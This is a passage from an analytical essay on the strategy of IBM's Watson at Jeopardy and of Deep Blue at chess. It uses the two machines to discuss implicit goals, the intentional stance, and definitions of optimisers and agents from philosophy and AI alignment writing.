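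In simulated matches against grand champions, Watson won 62.1 percent when it picked clues from left to right and top to bottom, and 71.4 percent when it used its full method for picking clues. Part of the improvement came from keeping Daily Doubles away from its opponents.

Watson looked for Daily Doubles when picking clues because its engineers had found in simulations that doing so won more games. The formula for picking a clue did not include the chance of winning the game, but Watson based its Daily Double bets on an explicit estimate of that chance.

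### When to buzz

Watson received each clue as a text file when it appeared on the studio screen. Once a light showed that the buzzers were live, Watson could press the button with a robotic finger, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy*. Stephen Baker, who wrote a book about the project, told Roell in *The best books on Watson* that the press took about a hundredth of a second. People could beat it only by anticipating when the host would finish the sentence, and anyone who buzzed too early was locked out for a quarter of a second.

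Watson tried to buzz if its confidence in its best answer was above a threshold, normally about 50 percent. The team argued that at 50 percent confidence, buzzing and staying silent both gain nothing on average, but silence gives the opponents a better chance to score. Some of the former contestants in the practice games objected strongly that this threshold was too low.

Tesauro and colleagues later calculated that, for a typical human contestant early in the game, it was too high. Let G be the increase in a player's chance of winning after a right answer, and N the change if the player leaves the clue to the others, which is negative. A wrong answer costs about G and also leaves the clue to the others. With confidence c, the player should buzz if

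cG + (1 − c)(N − G) ≥ N, which gives c ≥ G / (2G − N)

For a $1,000 clue early in a game, they estimated G at 3.25 percentage points and N at −0.96, which gave a threshold of 3.25 / 7.46, or about 44 percent. They thought a threshold of 50 percent might have been prudent for Watson, because it was slightly overconfident in that range and its wrong answers often revealed the right one to its opponents.

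In the last few clues before Final Jeopardy, Watson could calculate its buzzing threshold from its chance of winning, and the threshold was sometimes extreme. In one example, a single $2,000 clue remains and the opponents have $13,000 and $6,600.

| Watson's score | When it should buzz | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Just below $13,000 | Above 12% confidence | A right answer would put it in the lead |
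| Just above $13,000 | Above 65% confidence | A wrong answer would lose the lead |
| $23,000 | Never | Even a right answer would leave it short of a lockout |
| $25,000 | At any confidence | A right answer would secure a lockout, and a wrong one would do no real harm |

In some positions, a wrong answer gives a player a better chance of winning than a right one. Suppose the leader has $18,800, Watson is second with $10,000, and the last clue before Final Jeopardy is worth $1,200. The leader answers wrong and drops to $17,600, and Watson can answer on the rebound. If Watson is right, it has $11,200 and will probably need the leader to miss Final Jeopardy. If it is wrong, it has $8,800, exactly half the leader's score. The leader can then guarantee at least a tie by betting nothing, and probably will. In that case, Watson can tie for first by betting everything and answering correctly, which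 counts as a win in an ordinary game.

When the team tested the buzzing code, it calculated that a wrong answer gave Watson the best chance of winning in positions like this. But the strategy component controlled only whether Watson buzzed. The answering component would still have given its best answer, because Gondek and colleagues had trained it on whether answers were correct.

### How much the strategy helped

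Tesauro and colleagues compared Watson's methods with simpler ones, mainly in simulation.

| Decision | Simpler method | Gain in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Daily Double bets | Rules based on the scores, ignoring confidence | 6 percentage points, plus about 0.6 from live simulation near the end |
| Final Jeopardy bets | Bet enough to stay ahead when leading, and everything when behind | 3 points |
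| Picking clues | Left to right and top to bottom, or a simpler hunt for Daily Doubles | About 3 to 9 points |
| Buzzing near the end | Ordinary rules of thumb | 0.5 to 1 point, which the engineers call a guess |

Accounting for how likely Watson was to answer correctly produced half of the 6-point gain on Daily Doubles. Simulated Watson won 50 percent of its games with all the simpler methods and 70 percent with all the advanced ones.

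These gains depend on opponents behaving as modeled. The simulator predicted well, which is some reassurance, but 55 real games were too few to check an improvement of two or three points.

### Final Jeopardy and "Toronto"

In Final Jeopardy, Watson estimated its chance of being right from the category title, using its record on thousands of past categories. It worked out the probability of each of the eight combinations of right and wrong answers the three players could give, drew about 10,000 samples of its opponents' likely bets, and looked for the bet that won most often. When the team substituted bets chosen this way for those of second-placed contestants in 2,092 old games, those contestants' win rate rose from 28.2 to 34.4 percent.

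The engineers did not always let Watson make the bet it had calculated. Suppose the leader has $15,000 and the second player has $11,000. The leader's standard bet is $7,001, which beats the second player's best possible score by a dollar if the leader is right. A second player who expects this can bet less than $3,000 and win whenever the leader is wrong. A leader who expects that small bet can bet less than $1,000 and stay ahead whoever is right. But if the second player bets everything and both are right, the leader loses a game that the standard bet would have won.

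Watson sometimes calculated that a small bet was best. In the first series of practice games, the team overruled these bets, partly because the result could be embarrassing. They later allowed them in categories where Watson had unusually low confidence, such as US Presidents, Shakespeare and US Cities.

The Final Jeopardy category in the first game of the televised match was "U.S. Cities." Watson had $36,681, Rutter $5,400 and Jennings $2,400. The clue described a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a battle. Jennings and Rutter both answered Chicago, whose airports are O'Hare and Midway, but Watson answered "What is Toronto?????"

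The clue referred to the answer only as "its", so the category title was the only indication that the answer should be a U.S. city. *IBM's Watson Wins in 'Jeopardy,' Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography* (Rashid, 2011) reports David Ferrucci's explanation that category titles only weakly suggest the type of answer and that Watson tended to discount them. Baker gave Roell the example of a clue about Holden Caulfield under "American novelists", where the answer could be *The Catcher in the Rye*, a novel rather than a novelist.

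Some evidence also connected Toronto with the United States. Ferrucci noted that Illinois has a Toronto and that the Canadian city has an American League baseball team, according to Time's *Why Did Watson Think Toronto Is A U.S. City on ‘Jeopardy!’?*

Even a clear mismatch would only have lowered Toronto's score, because Watson did not discard candidates of the wrong type. Welty, Murdock and colleagues tested one of Watson's type detectors as a strict filter in *A Comparison of Hard Filters and Soft Evidence for Answer Typing in Watson*. Watson answered 55.3 percent of clues correctly when they used the detector to throw out every candidate that seemed to be the wrong type, and 67.9 percent when they used it only as evidence. With all the type scorers, it answered 70.4 percent correctly. A strict filter might have removed Toronto, but Watson would have lost many right answers on other clues.

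Watson was 14 percent confident in Toronto and 11 percent confident in Chicago, according to a passage from Baker quoted in Mind Matters' *Why did Watson think Toronto was in the U.S.A.?* (2019). It would not have buzzed on an ordinary clue, but it had to answer in Final Jeopardy. A group at IBM known as the "dumb team" tried to prevent embarrassing mistakes like this one. The engineers had considered letting Watson say it didn't know, but decided to let it guess.

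Watson had bet only $947. It placed the bet before it received the clue, when the only information it had was the category title, the scores and the fact that a second game was still to come. Rashid attributes the small bet to Watson's low confidence in its answer, which she puts at about 30 percent, but that can't be the reason because Watson had no answer yet. The 30 percent may have been its forecast for the category.

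For this bet, Watson used a table of its chances of winning the match for different first-game scores. It was already more than $31,000 ahead, so extra money would have improved those chances only a little. If it had bet everything, it would have finished the game with nothing, behind both opponents. Ferrucci said afterwards that he saw no reason for Watson to risk its money.

The bet wasn't a round number because the team had changed Watson's Daily Double betting for the match. In practice games, Watson had considered only multiples of $100, but by the match its code was fast enough to consider other amounts. It bet $6,435 and $1,246 on the two Daily Doubles it found that evening. The team had also prepared elaborate rules for the last bet of the second game, but Watson didn't need them because its lead was already too large for its opponents to overtake.

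## Can a program have a goal that is written nowhere in it?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Brainstorms* (1978), recalls how the designer of one chess program criticised another: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful for an opponent to know, because an early queen is easy to attack, and the designer added that one could usually count on chasing it around the board. Dennett points out that the tendency emerged from the program's other workings, and that nothing in the program amounted to the sentence "I should get my queen out early".

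Onlookers described Deep Blue and Watson in similar terms. Some of their descriptions match a structure in the machine, such as Watson's estimate of its chance of winning. Others match nothing that anyone wrote into the program, and it is harder to tell whether these describe an implicit goal or a purpose the onlooker made up.

Dennett told the story to argue against Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who held that organisms differ from other things because representations of the rules they follow help to cause what they do. Dennett thought this requirement was too strict. He wrote that his readers all believed that wild zebras don't wear overcoats, but the thought had probably never occurred to them, so it is hard to see when their brains could have recorded it. He also imagined hamsters whose decisions fit the mathematics of probability. One could use the mathematics to predict what they would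 do without expecting to find its formulas in their heads.

Watson's strategy component used a formula for the chance of winning when making Daily Double bets. Its method of picking clues also raised that chance, but without using such a formula.

### The intentional stance

Dennett had set out his general view in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which also uses a chess computer as its main example. He describes three ways to predict the computer's next move. The *physical stance* involves tracing the electricity through the circuits, which would work in principle but take an enormous amount of work. The *design stance* involves assuming that every part works as designed and following the program step by step. The *intentional stance* involves assuming that the computer has certain information and goals, and working out the most reasonable move given both.

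Suppose Kasparov attacks Deep Blue's queen with a knight. If he takes the intentional stance, he treats Deep Blue as having information about the attack and the goal of keeping its pieces, so he expects it to save the queen. He would have to work through a search of billions of positions to make the same prediction from the design stance. Dennett thought the best chess programs were already too complex in 1971 for their own designers to predict this way.

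When he calls such a machine an intentional system, he means only that one can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He sets aside whether it "really" has them and whether it is conscious. The choice of stance is practical, and one person can switch between stances, using the intentional stance to play against the machine, the design stance to redesign it, and the physical stance to repair it.

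Predictions from the intentional stance fail if the machine breaks down or is poorly designed. The program that brought its queen out early was poorly designed, so an opponent who assumed only that it would play sensibly would have expected it to hold the queen back. The rival designer did better by attributing a mistaken belief to it, but presumably had to see it play first. Dennett writes that one starts by assuming that the machine is highly rational and lowers that estimate wherever its play reveals a flaw. After enough corrections, one is back at the design stance.

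### What the running system represents

The philosopher Robert Cummins begins *Inexplicit Information* (1986) with the same story. He agrees that people can usefully describe a system in terms of things it never represents, but complains that Dennett does not ask how those descriptions relate to what the system does represent.

He first sets aside a case that he finds boring. A chess program might contain a rule for adopting, in certain circumstances, the goal of bringing out its highest-rated piece. If those circumstances usually arise early, the running program will often create the goal of bringing out the queen, although no programmer wrote that goal. This is an explicit goal, because the running system represents it and acts on it. So one can't reliably find a program's goals just by reading its text, and also has to know what it represents while it runs.

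Cummins suggests that if the running system never represents the goal, the information might instead be in the order of its steps, the world the program operates in, or the rules it executes.

### Information in the order of steps

Cummins imagines a program that looks for faults in electrical circuits and checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it reaches the instruction to check the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply works. It needs no stored record of this, because otherwise it could not have reached the instruction. He calls this *control-implicit* information.

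A chess program could end up bringing its queen out early in a similar way. Suppose it considers its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only if it finds no acceptable move with the others. If it accepts only aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, it will keep turning to the queen too soon.

Deep Blue's chips calculated the slow part of the evaluation only when the fast part had not settled the outcome. The fact that a chip was scoring pawn structure therefore carried the information that neither side was decisively ahead of what the search expected. Similarly, if Watson was running its slower tests on a candidate answer, that candidate had already passed the soft filter.

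A rule that Campbell and colleagues call "no progress" comes closer to a goal. It is based on the assumption that a good move is best played early. Suppose White's rook takes three moves to reach a square it could have reached in one, while Black's king steps aside and comes back. The same position could have arisen four ply sooner, so the search abandons the line. The rule had little effect in most positions but made a noticeable difference in blocked ones with few pieces.

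No part of Deep Blue scored a position by how long it had taken to reach. Still, someone watching it play a blocked endgame might have said that it disliked wasting time, and that would have been a fair summary of what the search left out.

### Information in the surroundings

Cummins's next example is a set of directions to his house that mentions only left turns, right turns and the number of houses to pass. The directions do not state where he lives, and nobody could work it out without following them in person or on a detailed map. But they still carry that information. If they led to the bus depot instead, someone who followed them could complain that he had given them the wrong information. The information is *domain-implicit* because it depends on the streets as much as on the directions.

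Bringing the queen out early could be a similar case. A program might try to control the centre of the board in a way that good opponents know how to exploit, so that it can protect its knights only by bringing out its queen. Cummins writes that it would then be misleading to say the program thinks it should bring the queen out, because if anyone has that goal, it is the opponent.

Deep Blue's opening book resembled his directions. It listed moves that often led to the tactically complicated positions Deep Blue played well, so an onlooker could have said that Deep Blue liked complications. But the book contained only moves, and whether they led to such positions also depended on the opponent's replies. Kasparov could play a move that wasn't in the book at any time, much as a road closure could disrupt the directions.

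Whenever Watson found a Daily Double, Jennings and Rutter could no longer use it. Yet Watson's formula for picking a clue had no term for what an opponent would gain from finding one. The effect on its opponents was domain-implicit, meaning that it came from the rules of the game. If the show had given each player a separate set of Daily Doubles, Watson could have used the same formula without taking any away from its opponents.

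"Watson tried to keep Daily Doubles from its opponents" is therefore a good description of what Watson did, and the rules of the show partly explain why it did so. Unlike bringing the queen out early, this effect was welcome, because it accounted for part of the method's gain in simulated games.

### Is following a rule the same as believing it?

Finally, Cummins supposes that the program does contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". He argues that even this program does not believe it should bring its queen out early. In his view, the programmer believed that, and the program merely executes the instruction. A rubber band executes the rule "if pulled, then stretch" in the same sense, and nobody thinks that rubber bands have beliefs about stretching.

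The program does represent other things, such as the positions of the pieces, which it stores and reasons from. For Cummins, something counts as a belief only if the system can use it as a premise in reasoning and can assess it against evidence. The program can do neither with the queen instruction. Even if the computer's disk holds a copy of the program, the software that runs the program reads that copy, and the chess program does not. If engineers build the instruction into a circuit, nothing represents it.

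Another of his examples shows why this matters. An expert repairer follows the rule "if the appliance doesn't start, find out if it is plugged in". A novice has the belief "if the appliance isn't plugged in, it won't start" and has to work out what to do. The novice is slower and makes different mistakes, but can also use the belief for other purposes, such as making sure a dangerous machine stays off. The expert's rule leads to only one action.

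Deep Blue had both stored and built-in rules. Its upper search was ordinary software, and its chips had fixed circuits that generated captures before other moves. The order of moves mainly affects how long a search takes, so Cummins's warning is right here. Deep Blue followed the rule, but saying it believed captures were usually best would not have helped anyone predict its moves.

The numbers in the two machines are harder to classify. Deep Blue stored its value for a pawn that shelters the king in a table, not as an instruction, and a program could change it before each search. The chip used the value to compute a score, which is at least a little like using a premise. But Deep Blue had no way to check whether the value was right; its engineers did that between games.

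Watson's weights come closer to meeting the other condition. Evidence shaped them during training, and Ferrucci was describing a result of this when he said that Watson tended to discount category titles, which it had learned to do from past clues. But the running system used the weights only to multiply scores and had no way to check them during a game, so they are not beliefs by Cummins's definition. His comparison to a rubber band is still too harsh for Watson, because the way a rubber band stretches does not depend on a record of where stretching has worked before.

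Someone who has never thought about zebras and overcoats can immediately use the belief that zebras don't wear them to answer a question or spot what is odd about a cartoon, whether or not their brain had already recorded it. Cummins's imaginary program can use its queen instruction only to move the queen. This limit seems a better reason to deny that the program has the corresponding belief than the lack of a stored sentence.

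### Trading pieces when the king is in danger

The clearest implicit goal in either machine is Deep Blue's goal of trading pieces when its own king was less safe than the opponent's. Deep Blue counted danger to a king for less as pieces left the board, and its engineers, Campbell and colleagues, write that this encouraged it to make such trades.

The following example uses invented numbers, and negative ones are bad for Deep Blue. A queen exchange halves the weight of king safety.

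| | Before the exchange | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to Deep Blue's king | −60 | −30 |
| Danger to the opponent's king | +20 | +10 |
| Total | −40 | −20 |

The exchange improves Deep Blue's score by 20 points, so Deep Blue will make it even if it loses up to 20 points in some other way, such as through a weaker pawn structure. If the opponent's king were the one in greater danger, the same exchange would lower the score by 20 points and Deep Blue would avoid it.

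No line of the program contains this policy. The machine had a rule for how much king safety should count and a search for high-scoring positions. The policy resulted from these together with the rules of chess, under which an exchange removes pieces and the opponent cannot always prevent it. In Cummins's terms, the tendency is partly in the rules that Deep Blue executed and partly in the domain.

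Like a goal, it also persists when circumstances change, a feature Shah emphasises. If Kasparov avoided exchanging queens, the search would give credit for exchanging rooks or knights instead. Deep Blue would find another way to simplify the position, as the route planner finds another road when a street is closed.

Because minimax applies the machine's own evaluation function to both sides, the same scaling would also lead Deep Blue to predict that Kasparov would seek exchanges when his king was less safe than its own. The tendency is a little more like a belief than the queen instruction is, since it affected both the moves Deep Blue chose and the moves it predicted from its opponent.

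It is not obvious what the goal was, because "make the king safer" and "take pieces off the board" usually lead to the same moves. An onlooker who said that Deep Blue was trying to protect its king would have been right most of the time. However, the scaling depended on the value and type of the remaining pieces, not on where they stood, so it would have lowered the estimated danger even if every remaining enemy piece was aimed at Deep Blue's king. Other patterns in the evaluation function might have picked up that threat, but the scaling itself rewarded having fewer pieces.

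The evidence for this tendency comes from Deep Blue's mechanism. The engineers do not report how often Deep Blue made such trades, so the tendency may have decided many moves or very few. In Dennett's example of the early queen, the evidence came from the program's play, where its designer had seen the pattern, and Dennett does not explain what produced it.

The engineers could easily have written this tendency into Deep Blue explicitly, as a bonus for every exchange made while its king was less safe. If the explicit version and the real one always chose the same moves, Dennett would describe them in the same way. He imagines two robots, Ruth and Sally, whose programs are equivalent but work differently inside, and he holds that any belief of Ruth's is also a belief of Sally's. This is reasonable for predicting the next move, but the internal difference matters to someone who wants to remove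 the tendency. They could simply delete the bonus from the explicit version, whereas in the real Deep Blue they would have to change the scaling, which would also change how the machine judged exposed kings when no exchange was about to happen.

### The rook move in game 1

Kasparov was winning the first game of the 1997 match when Deep Blue, on its 44th move, put a rook on the square d1. The move did nothing to stop his advanced pawns. He pushed one of them to the seventh rank, and the game ended.

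In his memoir *Behind Deep Blue*, Hsu blames the move on a bug. Members of a computer chess forum quote the passage in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*. Hsu writes that Deep Blue should have moved the rook to f5, which would have prolonged the game, but a bug related to time control made it play a random move. The same bug had appeared in a training match, where a smaller version of the machine gave up a pawn to the grandmaster Larry Christiansen for no chess reason. Joe Hoane fixed it on the night after game 1.

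The story became famous in 2012 through *The Signal and the Noise*, a book by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver argued that the move shook Kasparov's confidence because Kasparov thought it must be "a sign of superior intelligence" (quoted by Andy Boyd of the University of Houston). MacSurfer reports that Murray Campbell had told Silver the bug "may have made Kasparov misunderstand the capabilities of Deep Blue".

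Silver and Hsu disagree about what the machine did. Silver says Deep Blue could not select a move and fell back on choosing one at random, which makes the random choice sound like a safety feature. Hsu says it had selected a good move but then played a different one. Hsu's account is safer to rely on, because he was on the team and the same fault had appeared before.

They also disagree about which move upset Kasparov. Klint Finley noted in *Wired* that some people place it late in game 1 and others early in game 2. He quoted Seirawan praising a refined move of "defending while ahead". That can't be the rook move, because Deep Blue was losing when it played that move. Seirawan may have meant the quiet bishop move in game 2.

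Campbell became more doubtful about the effect on Kasparov. Twenty years after the match, he said he was not sure the theory was valid and pointed out that Deep Blue's position was already lost (CIO's *Twenty years after Deep Blue, what can AI do for us?*). Robert Hyatt, a chess programmer who took part in the forum discussion, called the theory "idle speculation" and said he had never seen Kasparov claim anything of the kind.

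Hyatt's first reaction is better evidence that people can see a purpose in a bug. He dismissed the idea of a random move as nonsense and argued that the rook move might have been the best one Deep Blue could find. Another member pointed out that this would have required an incredibly deep search. Hyatt changed his mind about the bug when someone quoted Hsu's book. He knew far more about chess programs than most spectators, but he had still looked for a reason behind a move caused by a bug.

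Hsu wrote that Deep Blue "intended" to play the move it failed to play, and a forum member who quoted the sentence asked what this could mean. Here it means that the search had ranked the move to f5 first, as the machine's records show, but the bug prevented Deep Blue from playing it. Others saw a deep purpose in the rook move it played instead, but the machine had no such purpose.

Kasparov also found the bishop move in game 2 suspicious. In the log that Hyatt reproduces, Deep Blue's search to a depth of 10 ply gave 55 points to the queen move that would have won material. At 11 ply, that score dropped to 32, and the bishop move scored higher, at 37. (The log seems to show that the whole search took 199 seconds, so the 15 minutes that Schaeffer and Plaat reported is probably wrong.) Hyatt's own program, Crafty, also ranked the queen move first initially, then switched to the bishop move.

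So anyone who said that Deep Blue had turned down the material because it saw a problem was roughly right. To the audience, the bishop move and the rook move both looked like strange choices by a strong machine. We can tell them apart using the log and the engineers' testimony. We could also do so with a longer run of games, since a real tendency should recur.

Dennett wrote in 1971 that one can predict a malfunction only from the physical stance. The rook move does not quite fit this claim, because no part had physically broken and the computer correctly executed faulty instructions. Someone who followed the actual code could in principle have predicted the move, while someone who relied on what each part was for would have expected the rook on f5. Both would be taking the design stance as Dennett describes it.

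### Did Watson know that it had won?

Soon after Watson's match, the philosopher John Searle published an article in the *Wall Street Journal* called "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'". It relied on an argument he had first made in 1980. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules for handling Chinese characters. People pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes out answers that make sense to Chinese readers, though he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle held that a computer is in the same position because it only manipulates symbols according to rules. He concluded that Watson did not understand the clues or its own answers, and did not know that it was playing a game or that it had won.

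Dennett's 1971 paper suggests one reply, which is that the intentional stance was meant to provide predictions, not understanding. He gave a more direct reply in *Higher Games* (MIT Technology Review, 2007), an essay about Deep Blue written before Watson's match, where he asked, "what do neurons know about chess?" Kasparov's brain consists of cells that know nothing about chess, yet Kasparov knows a great deal about it and knew that he had lost. The ignorance of a system's parts therefore doesn't settle whether the whole system knows anything.

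Searle could accept this and still disagree. He thought brains produce understanding through their biology, and that running a program is not enough to produce it. Dennett answers that nobody has described how a brain could choose a chess move except by some kind of computation. That is a good reason to think Kasparov's brain computes, but it does not show that computing is all there is to understanding, the claim Searle denied.

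Searle's argument is about understanding, and it applies equally to a program that plays well and one that plays badly. It does not change what Watson would do next. An opponent needs to know how much Watson will bet when it is behind, and the bet is the same whether or not anything in Watson understands what being behind means.

Whether Watson knew it had won is also a more ordinary question about behaviour. The strategy component stored the scores and reasoned from them when it bet, so it had at least part of what Cummins requires for knowledge. But the engineers describe nothing in Watson that used the result of the match after the last bet, whereas a person who knows they have won can relax or decide how to spend the money.

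Dennett found a similar gap in chess computers. He wrote that they could not judge when to accept a draw, because a human player makes that decision partly out of boredom, embarrassment or the sense that life is short. Either the programmers had to supply an arbitrary rule or the machine's handlers had to step in.

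## Did either machine maximise a single objective?

Neither machine maximised a single objective from start to finish. Deep Blue's search reduced each position it evaluated to one score, but the rule for calculating that score changed between moves, and Deep Blue played some moves without scoring them. Watson used one quantity to choose its answers and another to choose its bets. Whether the machines still count as optimisers or agents depends on which of the main definitions is used.

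### Deep Blue's changing scale

During a search, Deep Blue scored everything in points, including king safety, draws and moves that grandmasters had played before. At any moment, it therefore had a definite rate at which it would trade one advantage for another.

The rate could change between searches, because a program reset many of the values before each one to suit the position on the board. Suppose Deep Blue can aim for either of two otherwise equal positions, X and Y. In X it has a rook on an open file, and in Y it has a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop). The numbers in this example are invented.

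| | Value of the open file in X | Value of the passed pawn in Y | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for move 20 | 30 | 20 | X |
| Search for move 21 | 15 | 25 | Y |

On move 20, Deep Blue moves a rook towards the open file. On move 21 it ranks Y higher and, if Y is still within reach, starts advancing the pawn instead. It has then wasted the rook move, much as a person with inconsistent preferences in the coherence arguments pays a penny for each swap of drinks.

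A utility function gives each outcome one number. If the outcomes are positions, X must have a higher number than Y to explain move 20 but a lower number than Y to explain move 21, so no utility function over positions fits both moves.

Deep Blue's scores could have changed while its goal stayed fixed, if they were only estimates of something else, such as the chance of winning. A driver who hears about a traffic jam changes route without changing destination, and the opponent's reply to move 20 may have been new information of this kind. But the program that reset the values followed fixed rules, and someone could have run it in advance on the position that Deep Blue expected to reach. If it would already have favoured the passed pawn there, new information did not cause the change, and a sound estimate would have taken the change into account beforehand.

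Watson's betting shows how a scoring rule can change without this problem. Tesauro and colleagues trained separate neural networks for the two games of the televised match. They trained the second-game network first, used it to simulate how the match would end from many first-game scores, and then trained the first-game network on those results. The two networks could give different numbers for the same scores, but both estimated how well Watson would finish in the match. Deep Blue's successive scoring rules had no such common quantity to estimate.

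Deep Blue therefore lacked the consistency that a utility function over positions requires. It was more consistent about final results, always ranking a forced win first and a forced loss last. It still beat the world champion, so a very strong player can be incoherent. But its engineers had wanted to reset the values during the search as well, which would have removed much of the inconsistency, so they had a practical reason to make the machine more coherent.

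The stored moves are a separate difficulty, because Deep Blue never scored the positions that they led to.

### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Describing the outcomes more finely can make Deep Blue consistent again. "X, as judged on move 20" and "X, as judged on move 21" can count as two outcomes, each with its own number.

| What counts as an outcome | Does one utility function fit Deep Blue's choices? |
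|---|---|
| The result of the game | Yes where the search reached a forced win or loss, but it leaves most moves undecided |
| The position reached | No, because the ranking can flip between searches |
| The position reached, together with the position in which Deep Blue was choosing | Yes |
| The complete list of moves played | Yes, and the same is true of any player |

Fits become easier to find and less informative further down the table. In the third row, the function has to treat every position as new on each move, so knowing what Deep Blue preferred on move 20 does not help predict move 21. The last row is the trivial kind of fit that Shah described. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that even a bottle cap has such a fit, because it perfectly maximises the utility of behaving like a bottle cap.

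A useful definition of goal-directedness has to exclude some utility functions, and Shah admits in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* that he does not know how to do this in theory. He would not count "follow this particular policy" as a goal, or "pick actions that start with the letter A", even though a program could search its options for such actions. The later definitions can be read as different attempts to decide which utility functions to exclude.

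### One Watson or two?

In decision theory, an agent needs both probabilities and utilities. One can argue that Watson was a single agent because its answering component supplied the probabilities and its strategy component supplied the utilities. A person also uses separate abilities to remember a capital city and to decide how much to bet on the answer, but is still considered one agent.

The argument against treating Watson as a single agent maximising its chance of winning is that its answering component chose the answer as well as reporting probabilities. In the rare positions where a wrong answer improves a player's chance of winning, such an agent would answer wrongly on purpose, but Watson would still have given its best answer.

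A wrong answer was less likely to help Watson in the televised match, because an extra clue would have settled a tie for first place, whereas in an ordinary game a tie counted as a win. "Watson was trying to win" therefore describes nearly everything it did against Jennings and Rutter. The two components still had different objectives, which would have conflicted in some positions.

Even the strategy component did not maximise one quantity in every decision. It picked clues with a formula that left out the chance of winning. The team's limits on risk made its Daily Double bets nearly a third less risky on average, but slightly reduced its expected wins. The team also overruled some of its Final Jeopardy bets. All of these can be seen as ways to compensate for errors in the estimates, but the team was also influenced by concern about embarrassment, which does not affect whether a game is won.

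*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) analyses a learning system with a similar division of labour. One part, the *critic*, predicts the reward that each action will bring, and another, the *actor*, takes the action with the highest prediction. If Y is the predicted reward and R is the actual one, the actor's utility is Y and the critic's is −(R − Y)², so the critic does best when its predictions are accurate. A detailed diagram of the system shows two agents, while a coarser one that leaves out the predictions shows a single agent that pursues reward.

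Kenton and colleagues accept both diagrams as accurate. Drawing the critic as the only agent is a mistake, however, because the system then appears not to be trying to influence the reward. Similarly, someone who studied only Watson's answering component would wrongly conclude that Watson ignored its opponents' scores. The comparison is inexact because a critic only informs the choice of action, while Watson's answering component chose what Watson said. But it suggests that "one or two?" can't be answered without specifying how much detail the description should include.

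### Searching for a high score

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans, policies or strategies for those that score high on "some objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". This definition depends on how the system works internally, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search through any options. The person who designed it was the optimiser, because they looked through possible designs and found one that worked.

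Deep Blue was clearly an optimiser when it searched, because it compared possible lines of play by a score that its chips calculated. It was not an optimiser when it played a move stored in its opening book, because the grandmasters who built the book had done the searching beforehand.

The definition does not require the objective to stay the same, so the changing values do not matter here. However, Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective. They call this assumption reasonable, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. Deep Blue is a reason for caution about the assumption, because it searched on a vast scale but its objective was coherent only within each search.

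Watson's strategy component also qualifies, since it compared possible bets by a value that it calculated.

Watson's answering component is harder to classify. It ranked up to several hundred candidate answers by confidence and gave the top one, which sounds like a search through possible outputs for a high score, so it seems to fit the wording of the definition. But Hubinger and colleagues write that neural networks that classify images are not, in general, optimisers. Such a network also typically scores every possible label and outputs the highest, although its list of labels is fixed and Watson had to find its candidates first. The example therefore suggests that Watson's answering component was not an optimiser either.

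### Choosing by predicted consequences

Yudkowsky uses the word *consequentialist* for a related idea. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes a consequentialist as choosing among available policies "on the basis of their predicted consequences". It does X because it forecasts that X will lead to Y, and it prefers Y to the alternatives. To do this, it must be able to forecast outcomes, rank them, and use the forecasts to choose its action.

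The entry counts chess programs that search far ahead as consequentialists within a narrow domain. Deep Blue fit this description when it was searching, because it forecast positions, ranked them and chose its moves accordingly. It forecast only chess positions, while a human player's forecasts can cross into other domains. In the entry's example, a chess move wins a game, which wins a tournament, which wins prize money, which pays for a rented car to fetch milk.

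The entry uses *pseudoconsequentialist* for systems that behave as if they were choosing by consequences but don't forecast any. Spiders weave webs that catch prey because natural selection favoured ancestors whose webs did so. The extended book worked similarly, giving bonuses to moves that had gone well for grandmasters. Such methods depend on the future resembling the past. Natural selection did not immediately adjust when people began using birth control, and a bonus based on old games doesn't reflect a strong reply that nobody has yet played.

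Watson's strategy component was consequentialist because it chose bets by forecasting Watson's chance of winning. The answering component estimated whether an answer was correct but did not forecast what would happen once Watson gave it, so it was not consequentialist.

The entry also claims that people can describe a weak chess program by its habits, such as trying to control the centre. As a program becomes much stronger than any human, however, the best prediction is that it will play whatever wins, and no description of its habits can override that. Deep Blue had not reached this point. Benjamin recalled that the team may have set the value of levers unusually high. If so, someone who knew this could have predicted some pawn moves better than by asking which move was best.

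A reader of the entry objected that an expert might be able to tell two superhuman programs apart by their style, if one attacked like the champion Mikhail Tal and the other defended like Tigran Petrosian. That need not contradict the claim, which is only that style does not lead such a program away from the winning moves. Where several moves win, a program's style can decide among them.

Yudkowsky (1999) had earlier taken a much lower view of the machine. In *Re: Deep Blue - white paper*, a mailing-list message, he wrote that its feat could not be compared to cognition and called it "an autonomic process that happened to play chess". He said it followed single lines for 60 moves, well beyond the roughly 40 ply that Hsu reported, but attributed its victory to brute force.

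The two judgements are less opposed than they look. "Autonomic" suggests a process that continues without thought, like a heartbeat, and in 1999 he was denying that Deep Blue's play resembled thinking. The encyclopedia entry requires only forecasts and preferences, and brute force can supply forecasts. But the entry treats look-ahead chess as a narrow case of what it calls cognition, so that word, at least, now covers what he had excluded.

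### Would the machine adapt?

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their policy "if their actions influenced the world in a different way". A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

Their main example is a mouse standing between two squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

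0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

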